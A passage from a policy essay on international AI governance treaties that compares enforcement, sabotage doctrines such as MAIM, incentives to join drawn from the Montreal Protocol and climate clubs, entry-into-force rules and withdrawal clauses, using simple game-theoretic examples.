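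Majority voting let OPCW members reach a verdict that Russia wanted to prevent. They could not impose a serious penalty, because the OPCW had few privileges to withdraw and Russia could block further measures in the Security Council. Without the Council's authorisation, the United States struck a Syrian airbase in 2017 and attacked more targets with Britain and France in 2018. The first strike did not end the use of chemical weapons, as OPCW investigators later attributed two chlorine attacks in early 2018 to Syrian forces. An AI regime that controlled the supply of chips could impose a heavier penalty by majority vote than the OPCW could.

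### How the snapback against Iran worked

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN lifted sanctions. The negotiators expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back, so they designed a procedure that a veto could not block, which diplomats called "snapback". If a party to the agreement complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

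France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal to wait six months failed a week later, also with four votes, and the sanctions returned on schedule. The mechanism worked as its designers intended in the narrow sense that Iran's supporters on the Security Council could not stop it.

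It was much less effective as a penalty. Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019, the year after the United States abandoned the agreement. The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, but almost every other Council member said it had lost the right by leaving. The Europeans waited until weeks before the procedure was due to expire, and by then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Iran then abandoned an arrangement with the IAEA for resuming inspections, so the penalty also made later violations harder to detect.

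"Automatic" penalties therefore still need somebody willing to start them and other states willing to apply them. An AI treaty could let the regime's technical staff start the countdown and could omit the expiry date. Chips with expiring licences, if engineers can make them secure, would reduce the need for other states to cooperate. Russia and China could keep trading with Iran, but a chip without a valid licence would stop working even if its owner's allies opposed the penalty.

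Automatic penalties make mistakes dangerous. A false alarm that switched off a country's data centres could also shut down its hospitals and banks, and a government that feared this might never join. Automatic triggers seem best suited to measures that members can reverse within days, such as holding back the next shipment of chips. Penalties that do lasting damage should require a vote by the members other than the accused.

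### When members may use sabotage or force

The MIRI draft explicitly allows violence, which most arms-control treaties don't mention. Its Protective Actions would let a member with credible evidence of a forbidden superintelligence project sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or bomb its hardware. Scher and colleagues think this threat is central to deterrence, and that writing it down allows the treaty to limit it.

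Except in an emergency, an attack could come only after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to publish its target and its conditions for stopping, and could not seek to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

Under this arrangement, any member could attack on its own judgement of the evidence, but an official inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China. A member unsure of its intelligence could find it easier to bomb a site than to get inspectors into it. The review would not help much if the attacker were the United States or China, because both would sit on the council. A treaty could fix most of this problem by allowing force only after the suspected state had refused an inspection.

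Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) centre their own proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*, on sabotage. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to gain permanent dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to renege on treaties not backed by the threat of force.

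### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try to finish it.

The attempt costs something, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Suppose a successful project would be worth 15 and cost 3. If losing the project is the only penalty, sabotage has to succeed at least 80% of the time to deter the attempt. With an extra penalty of 6 for anyone caught, the figure falls to 57%.

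MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one, and they can rebuild data centres or switch to others. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other, but both continued developing AI more slowly. The sample of games is small, but it fits the view that sabotage delays development. To deter a determined state, the saboteur would have to threaten harm beyond the project, which would also increase the risk of war.

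Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the proposal can be useful even if it does not stop the rival. A state that expects sabotage has to divert money from research to protection, and it may choose less alarming methods. If it ignores repeated warnings, its rivals learn how far it intends to go. These advantages are real, but they only slow a race, whereas the MIRI draft is meant to prevent one.

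### Where to draw the line

A threat also needs a trigger that the other side can recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja propose using fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without human help, as the trigger. They cite projections that this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to interrupt it.

Wildeford and Delaney answer in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that progress towards such a point would be gradual, so a rival would have no obvious moment to act. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, automated research might look much like ordinary programming from outside. MIRI adds that some forecasters think the last stage could go too fast for anyone to respond. It also finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state needs that access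 to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats do not have to be precise. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring nuclear retaliation. This is partly right, but an attacker knows that it is attacking a power grid, while AI developers may not know beforehand whether their next model will be able to automate research.

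MIRI's solution is to draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. Its later draft treaty does this by limiting clusters and training runs. But this line also covers a great deal of harmless work, and a state would be threatening war over a building full of computers that might never produce anything dangerous.

### Enforcement against a nuclear power

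The precedents Scher and colleagues give for military Protective Actions are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons, whereas the states most likely to build superintelligence do. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept American superiority in AI rather than risk such a response.

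This is the same vague American threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as proof that ambiguity works. If it protects the power grid, it may well protect American data centres too, and then China could not credibly threaten to sabotage them. The reply would have to be that a small, covert attack on one project is too minor to provoke a nuclear response. That is plausible for the lowest steps of the ladder, but those steps are also the least likely to stop a major project.

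Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that the race itself creates the danger of war, with or without their proposal. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed escalation ladders and better inspections would make them less likely to misjudge each other. This is the best argument for the proposal, but it supports the talks and inspections more strongly than the threat of sabotage, since a treaty could provide talks and inspections without the threat.

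The proposal also asks states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This conflicts with the need to protect model weights from theft. Some protections, such as safeguards against theft by staff, need not prevent a foreign air strike, but a network secured against criminals is also harder for foreign intelligence services to break into.

### The legal problem with striking first

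The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". ARROWS's *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a law firm's guide, explains that on a strict reading any earlier strike is presumptively illegal, although states have increasingly claimed a right to act before an attack comes. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the harm might be years away. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. A state that relied on that forecast today would be taking a considerable legal risk.

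The MIRI draft would have members consent in advance. The African Union's founding act offers some precedent, since it lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, though the union has never used this power. But the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that contradicts a fundamental norm of international law. Many lawyers think the ban on aggression is such a norm. Advance consent also would not authorise an attack on a state that never signed.

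Even in a lawful war, an attacker may strike only military targets. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that some argue the rule permits strikes on data centres that armed forces own or operate but protects those that commercial providers run for civilian customers. On that view, a company's frontier training site would usually be protected unless its work had a clear military use.

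On 1 March 2026, drones attacked three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented deliberate military attack on commercial data centres. According to Lawfare, Iran claimed that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations, and American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres four days later. So states can and will attack data centres. But these attacks are poor evidence that a threat made in peacetime would stop a nuclear power from training a model, because the countries involved were already fighting and neither the United Arab Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

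### Other ways to restrain a great power

RAND researchers on the subject have since looked for alternatives to preventive attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the United States better able to withstand a rival's breakthrough, so that coming second would not be a disaster.

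In the penalty model, resilience lowers g, because a cheat gains less if its rivals can withstand whatever it builds. Halving g from 12 to 6 in the middle row of the table would cut the necessary penalty from 150 to 75 and raise the value of joining from 3 to 4.5, without threatening anyone. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences could keep up, because some AI-enabled weapons may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to stop. Even if they are right about superintelligence, resilience would still help against lesser violations.

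In one case, a nuclear power also corrected a violation without being attacked. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied any breach for years. The United States kept raising the matter and made the radar an obstacle to a new treaty on strategic weapons, which the Soviet government wanted. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. This took six years and a reforming leader. The unfinished radar did no harm in the meantime, but a secret training run could be over in a month. Pressure of this kind also works only on a government that wants something the other members can withhold.

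## Make joining worth more than staying out

A state joins a regime if membership is worth more to it than staying out. Members can raise the value of membership by offering technology, money or a say in the rules, and lower the value of staying out by refusing to trade with outsiders. Protection from dangerous AI is a poor reward for joining, because outsiders benefit from it too. A government might well prefer that other governments restrain their AI companies while its own companies carry on.

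Barrett (1998) argues that the main constraint on international cooperation is deterring free riders, and that making members comply is secondary. Roughly, the worst a member can do by cheating is to behave like a non-member, so a treaty that can deter states from staying out can also deter its members from cheating. This reasoning works for pollution but less well for AI, where a secret cheat can do better than an open outsider because it gets the members' chips while its rivals hold back. An AI regime has to deter both free riding and cheating, and the benefits that attract honest states can also attract cheats.

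### How the Montreal Protocol drew states in

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, used both methods. From 1990 its members could not import the controlled gases from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the gases to them. Members also banned imports from non-members of products containing the gases, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods made with the gases but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided this was impractical. A non-member was exempt from the bans if it proved that it met the protocol's limits.

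Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the gases per person each year got ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out at first, because switching to other chemicals would cost money and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus up to $80 million if more countries, mainly China and India, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

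*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* traces the Montreal Protocol's growth from 24 countries in 1987 to every member of the United Nations. Developed countries stopped using CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world was due to follow by 2010. Illegal production of CFC-11 in China after 2010 shows that universal membership does not guarantee compliance.

### Free riding or coordination

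Barrett attributes this success to the trade bans changing the kind of problem governments faced. Suppose 20 equal states consider a treaty that costs each member 6. Without trade measures, every state does better outside, whatever the others do. Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and each broken trading relationship costs both sides 1. If k of the other 19 states have joined, staying out costs a state k, while joining costs it 6 plus 1 for each of the 19 − k outsiders. Joining is better once 13 of the others have joined.

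The treaty falls apart if it has fewer members than that number, but above it every state wants to join, and once all have joined, none loses any trade. Getting to 13 is difficult, but a clause that delays the treaty until 14 states have ratified it largely solves this, because no state risks getting stuck in a treaty with few members. *Earth stewardship* describes the same change, from a situation in which selfish choices harm everyone to one in which each country wants to do its part if most others do.

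Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a public good produces a coordination game "at best". Such a game can still end badly, because nobody joining is also a stable outcome.

The main counter-argument is that ozone was an easy case. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, drawing on the lawyer Cass Sunstein, notes that CFCs had reasonable substitutes, scientists strongly agreed, people could easily understand the threat of skin cancer, and the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and give it about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2075. The same spending would have given it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country had acted.

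Those figures explain why the United States pushed for a treaty, but they explain much less about why a country with few skin cancers and a growing refrigerator industry would sign it. The bans and the fund probably mattered to such a country. The bans also stopped producers from moving to a non-party and selling back to members. These effects are hard to separate because they operated at once, and some scholars emphasise other features. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, credit equity, flexibility and accountability.

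Countries could give up ozone-depleting coolants and still keep food cold, but nobody has a harmless substitute that does everything a frontier model does. An AI regime would therefore have to rely more on incentives to join than the ozone regime did.

### What a small tariff could achieve

Nordhaus (2015) quantifies this idea in *Climate Clubs*. Members of his proposed club would each charge at least an agreed price per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted at home and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He rejects the more common proposal to tax imports by their carbon content. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a tax would hardly affect emissions from its coal-fired power stations.

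Without penalties, climate coalitions stay small. In a simple model with identical countries, the only stable coalitions have two or three members, because each new member raises the carbon price the coalition wants to charge, and a higher price means a country saves more by quitting. Bourany (2024) notes that the UN's climate conferences have failed to produce decisive binding agreements.

Nordhaus illustrates the effect of a tariff with the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other high-income countries at a carbon price of $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

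| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the United States' gain from joining is the $36.7 billion it would make from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. This tariff gain shrinks as more countries join, but even without it, joining would be worth about $7 billion more than staying out.

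Nordhaus then tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on 15 world regions. No region joined without a tariff. At a price of $25, a 1% tariff left six regions outside, and 3% was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation. A price of $50 required a tariff of about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. With mid-range tariffs, the club achieved less at $100 than at $50, because most countries preferred paying the tariff to joining.

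A ban on frontier training is more like the $100 price than the $25 one because members would have to give up a lot. With only a modest penalty for staying out, the ban could attract fewer members and have less effect than a milder rule.

Nordhaus makes two large assumptions, that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments change trade law to allow the tariffs. He also counts partial success, since a climate club with 13 of the 15 regions still cuts most emissions. In an AI regime, the two absent regions could be the ones with the AI chips. Across all the combinations with a tariff, Canada joined 88% of the time and the United States 70%, but China only 63% and India 53%.

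Tariffs also differ from chip bans in who bears the cost. A small tariff benefits the country that charges it. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2% tariff even as the club's only member, so such a club could start small. Under a ban on chip sales, the seller loses sales. This is closer to the example with 20 states, in which a small club hurts its own members. The governments of the chip suppliers would have to make the first sacrifice.

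### The nuclear and chemical bargains

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies more on offering benefits to members. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help in obtaining it, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons.

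For a long time, non-members could also get the main benefit. A supplier could sell a reactor to an outsider as long as inspectors monitored that reactor, even if the buyer had other nuclear sites that nobody inspected. In 1992 the main exporters, working through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activities. In 2008 they exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. The exemption may have had good diplomatic reasons, but it showed that a country with a large enough market can get the main benefit of membership without joining.

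Peaceful technology also carried risks. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI chips pose a worse version of this problem, since the chips that run a hospital's software can also train a forbidden model.

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts more pressure on outsiders. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists. Members may not transfer anything on the first list, which includes nerve agents, to a non-party. Since 2000, the convention has also banned them from trading chemicals on the second list with non-parties. Chemicals on the third list have large commercial uses, so members may sell them to outsiders that certify peaceful use.

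The prospect of these restrictions affected even the United States. Its powerful chemical industry estimated that staying out of the convention could cost up to $600 million a year in exports and lobbied for ratification, which the Senate approved days before the convention took effect in 1997. A chip ban could give companies that depend on imported chips a similar reason to want their countries to join, though companies that train frontier models would lobby against the limits.

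### Three versions for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's regulators enforce agreed safety standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise airlines. Members would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI, and could also ban exports of specialised chips to those countries. Certification could require a country to impose both bans, so that members would share the cost of excluding outsiders.

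Certifying countries keeps the organisation small and leaves each government to supervise its own companies. The main weakness is the import rule, because a customs officer cannot see whether an engineer used AI to design a pump, and before long nearly every product may be made with some help from AI. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up a similar rule for goods made with CFCs. Governments could enforce the import rule more easily against AI services and products sold as AI. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which would be a serious gap if armed forces trained their own frontier models.

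Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a club of countries that would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate so that non-members could not undercut them. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe expects the United States and its allies to lead. They control most of the chip supply chain, and some of them already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group. Such a club would offer a lot to a country without its own chips, but much less to China.

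*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, goes furthest, since it would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. But a protective response can mean an air strike, so a government outside the agreement might not consider this a positive incentive.

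The draft would still let outsiders rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. This is safe enough, because inspectors would watch those chips, but it weakens the incentive to join. A state that wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices could get it without becoming a member. Members could ban such rentals, as Scher and colleagues suggest, or charge outsiders more. Charging more seems the better first step, since a total ban would push outsiders towards sellers of unmonitored chips.

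### What would attract a state that makes its own chips

In the example with 20 states, a state facing a united club loses 19 by staying out and 6 by joining. If it can replace half of what it loses by staying out, it still loses 9.5, so it joins. If it can replace more than about two-thirds, it loses less than 6 by staying out, and no trade ban will make it join. The numbers are only illustrative, but China is becoming better able to replace what it would lose as its chip industry grows.

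The obvious offer to China is access to better chips and the machines that make them, but it is also the most dangerous, because China would keep the machines if it later left. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about a state that joins, builds a chip industry and then withdraws. Offering finished chips in monitored data centres would be safer but less valuable.

A great power may care more about restraint by its rival than about chips. Suppose an agreement that binds both China and the United States has a net value of 4 to China, while an unrestrained race is worth 3 and restraint by the United States alone is worth 15. China stays out if the American limits apply regardless of whether it joins. If the limits apply only once both countries have ratified, staying out leaves China with the race, so it joins. The same reasoning applies to the United States. Making the agreement conditional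 on both powers requires no payment or technology transfer.

However, the margin is small. If China thought it would probably win the race, it might value the race at 6 and refuse to join. Equal votes, access to the other side's monitoring data and relief from existing export controls could all help make joining worth more. The MIRI draft offers the first two. But if one power considers itself well ahead, the other would have to offer it more than parity, and it is hard to see what that would be.

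### What poorer states would need

Most poorer states have no frontier developers to restrain. Their main contribution would be to keep smuggled chips and hidden data centres off their territory, which requires customs officers, a register and some technical staff. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay these extra costs. Under the MIRI draft, only Executive Council members contribute to the regular budget, so other states would pay no dues. However, the draft's main text provides no comparable fund for customs work or registers.

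Many governments would want more than money for inspectors before joining. They would want the use of good AI systems in schools, clinics and farming, and some assurance that the leading states would not keep the technology to themselves. Members could offer free or cheap computing time in monitored data centres. This would hand over less dangerous capability than delivering chips, and members could scale it up quickly. But a government that runs its public services on another country's computers depends on that country, so it would reasonably ask for guaranteed supply or an inspected data centre on its own soil.

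Nordhaus would exempt low-income countries until they reach middle income. For AI, the number of chips in a country is a better criterion than income. A small, poor state that hosts a huge foreign data centre matters far more to the regime than a richer one with a few hundred chips. Montreal's limit of 0.3 kg per person worked similarly, because it excluded developing countries that were already heavy users from its more lenient terms.

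Nordhaus also warns against bargaining over side payments. If three regions split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and any other division can be upset the same way. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Caparrós and Finus that agreements among unequal countries fail without payments. A fixed formula for payments is a reasonable compromise. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid the extra costs of compliance, which members could at least estimate, so they did not have to renegotiate the whole bargain each time a state joined.

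### How much to ask at the start

The Vienna Convention of 1985 set up cooperation on the ozone layer without any limits. The Montreal Protocol then required rich countries to cut their use of CFCs, at first by only half over about a decade. Members agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992. For gases already on the list, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits for everyone without fresh ratification. States therefore joined while the limits were modest, knowing that they could later become strict.

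Starting with light obligations attracts more members and gives inspectors time to learn. Scher and colleagues recommend starting with transparency and confidence-building measures for political reasons. The danger is that the treaty stays weak, a risk Villalobos and Maas see in framework conventions.

For AI, delay creates further problems. If the full limits arrive after four years and training becomes three times as efficient each year, developers will by then need only 1/81 of the compute for a given capability. States could also use the early stages to hide chips. The order of the duties therefore matters more than their number. A chip register should come first, because it burdens members least and late registration is the hardest mistake to repair. Limits on training could follow on a schedule that members accept when they join, and each step would take effect unless a majority voted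 to stop it.

A regime can also set different obligations for different states. Iverson (2024) models a two-tier climate club in which second-tier countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. In the model, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union. Global emission cuts are four and a half times as large as they would be without coordination, but only a third of the efficient level.

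That is a good result for a problem in which every tonne counts. But for AI, a second-tier state that enforced only a third of a training ban would be a refuge for the training it still allowed. The tiers would have to divide the duties differently. Every member would keep a full register of its chips, and only the states capable of frontier training would accept inspectors in their laboratories. Barrett makes a related criticism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It bundled all sectors and greenhouse gases into one agreement, which made enforcement depend on the weakest part. Separate agreements on chips, training and stolen weights might be easier to join and to enforce.

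### Two powers, a club or everyone

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. An agreement between two governments is the quickest to negotiate, so it makes sense as a start. But the two would need Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to join almost at once to control the chip supply. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two powers could attract nearly all other states. That is plausible for most countries, but less certain for India or France, which might resent a council on which they have no seat.

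A club of allies could control the supply chain from the first day, but it would also give China a strong reason to finish building its own. Negotiations among all states could take years and would produce the most legitimate text, but probably also the weakest. The experiments in which groups grew from pairs also support starting small, though later members will want some influence over the rules.

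### When the treaty takes effect

Most treaties bind nobody until a certain number of states have ratified. This rule protects the first states to ratify from bearing the burden alone, but it also gives the last states needed to reach that number power over whether the treaty takes effect.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from opening for signature to taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | 15 months |
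| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The US, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 4 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including 55% of rich countries' emissions | 7 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Still waiting after 30 years |

The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until it is ratified by all 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had a nuclear reactor. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 other states have ratified, but they cannot bring the treaty into force without these nine.

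Unanimity is hard to achieve even when every state is keen. If each of 44 states independently has a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is only 10%. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, it would be 93%. States whose ratification is required also gain bargaining power. After the United States rejected Kyoto, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia, which ratified after the European Union had backed Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

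The test-ban treaty has done some good even though it has not entered into force. Its monitoring stations operate, and North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025. But its inspectors have no right to visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. An AI regime could likewise start its register and monitoring provisionally, before its limits bind anyone.

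The example of China and the United States suggests that the limits themselves should take effect only once both have ratified the treaty, because neither would restrain itself without the other. Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty could also set a threshold based on a share, such as ratification by states that together hold 80% of the world's chipmaking capacity. Naming any other state would give it a veto. If a new state became capable of frontier training before the treaty took effect, the founders could decide whether to wait for it.

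### When easy entry admits cheats

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union offered it power reactors in return. It delayed the required inspection agreement until 1992 while it continued work at a site that could produce plutonium. Joining was easy because the treaty let a state become a party before admitting inspectors.

A state that means to cheat will join if it can collect the benefits before anyone finds out. Suppose an AI regime delivers 10,000 chips a year to a new member and takes two years to complete its first full inspection. By then the member has 20,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five months. Existing members could instead require a full inspection before the first delivery and then send the chips in small instalments.

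Inspections before entry can also separate honest applicants from dishonest ones. If membership is worth 5, and an honest state would lose 1 from the inspection through inconvenience and lost secrecy while a cheat would lose 8 because its hidden sites would be exposed, only the honest state applies. This depends on inspectors finding hidden sites, and current methods reliably find only large ones, so a state with a few hundred secret chips would pass.

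Keeping suspected cheats out also has a drawback, because inspectors have no right to enter a non-member's territory. When North Korea finally admitted inspectors in 1992, they soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. Members should therefore be more willing to admit a suspect state when membership gives it little that it could not get outside. Early admission is sensible if the state receives only computing time that members can cut off, but risky if it receives chips, equipment or model weights.

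## Make leaving costly without making states afraid to join

Bremmer and Suleyman want states to join an AI regime easily and to lose a lot if they leave it. These aims conflict because, before signing, a government will consider how it could leave. If it might be trapped in an agreement that has come to harm its interests, staying out looks safer.

The law of treaties offers such a government limited reassurance. Under Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no exit clause usually needs every other party's consent to leave. Article 62 allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the party still has to do. This test is hard to pass. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected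 Hungary's attempt to leave a dam-building treaty on this ground.

A member of an AI treaty might find it even harder. Finke's example of such a change is an outsider catching up with the members. Every negotiator would have considered that, so a member could hardly call it unforeseen. A state that wants to be free to leave if an outsider catches up needs a clause that allows it.

Arms-control treaties usually have a "supreme interests" clause. It lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party usually has to name the events, but it alone judges whether they are serious enough. In practice, the clause requires only an explanation and a waiting period.

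### Why governments want a way out

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 3.5% of the treaties concluded after 1945 had lost any members to withdrawal, which suggests that a few treaties turned out badly for many members.

Governments cannot know how a treaty will turn out, so an exit clause works like insurance. More of them will ratify the treaty if they can leave later, and they may accept deeper commitments. But members who expect others to leave at the first inconvenience will put less into the agreement. Helfer also warns that making exit too hard could keep states from ever agreeing, or lead large numbers of them to break the rules if compliance became unexpectedly burdensome.

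A notice period can discourage withdrawal without making states afraid to join. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied notice periods across 86 agreements. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the case for long periods, which is that members can still leave if the agreement turns out badly for them, but not overnight.

Some governments threaten to leave a treaty to get better terms. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, then cancelled the notice after getting the changes it wanted on airlines' liability. In an AI regime, the United States and China could make such threats more effectively than anyone else, because the regime could hardly work without them.

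Omitting an exit clause does not stop states from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, though neither organisation's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. They all returned within a few years, and the organisations treated them as members who had been absent. A health organisation can tolerate such an absence, but a state that left an AI regime for a few years would have more than enough time to train a forbidden model.

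### How the cost of leaving affects joining

A simple model shows the conflict between easy entry and costly exit. Suppose membership has an 80% chance of being worth 6 to a state and a 20% chance of being worth −20, perhaps because a rival outside the regime pulls ahead. In the bad case, the state can leave and take a total loss of K instead.

If K is below 20, the state leaves in the bad case, so joining is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × K, or 4.8 − 0.2K. If K is above 20, the state stays and bears the loss, and joining is worth 0.8 however large K becomes.

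| Cost of leaving (K) | Value of joining | Joins if staying out is worth 3 | Joins if staying out is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 3.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 3.0 | Just | Yes |
| 15 | 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 0.8 | No | Yes |

A regime can therefore be costly to leave and easy to join only if outsiders gain little, which is another reason to reserve some benefits for members. For a state that makes its own chips and could get 3 by staying out, K can be at most 9.

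An exit cost of 9 will keep a state from leaving if it loses 5 by staying, but not if it loses 20. The cost can therefore still discourage members from leaving over ordinary inconveniences.

The possibility of cheating also limits how large K should be. Suppose that, in the bad case, the state could stay and cheat secretly, with an average payoff of −12 after accounting for the risk of punishment. If K is above 12, the state will cheat instead of leaving, and the other members will lose the warning that an open exit would have given them. A state should therefore lose less by leaving than it would expect to lose by cheating.

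Members can also reduce what a state loses in the bad case. If they could adjust the rules so that an unlucky state lost 8 instead of 20, joining would be worth 3.2 even if leaving were impossible, so the state that could get 3 by staying out would join.

### North Korea's two notices

In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires for withdrawal. American diplomats used the time to negotiate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the freeze lasted about eight years.

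The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Many other parties have never accepted this withdrawal as valid. An AI treaty could prevent the same dispute by requiring a state that cancels or suspends its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

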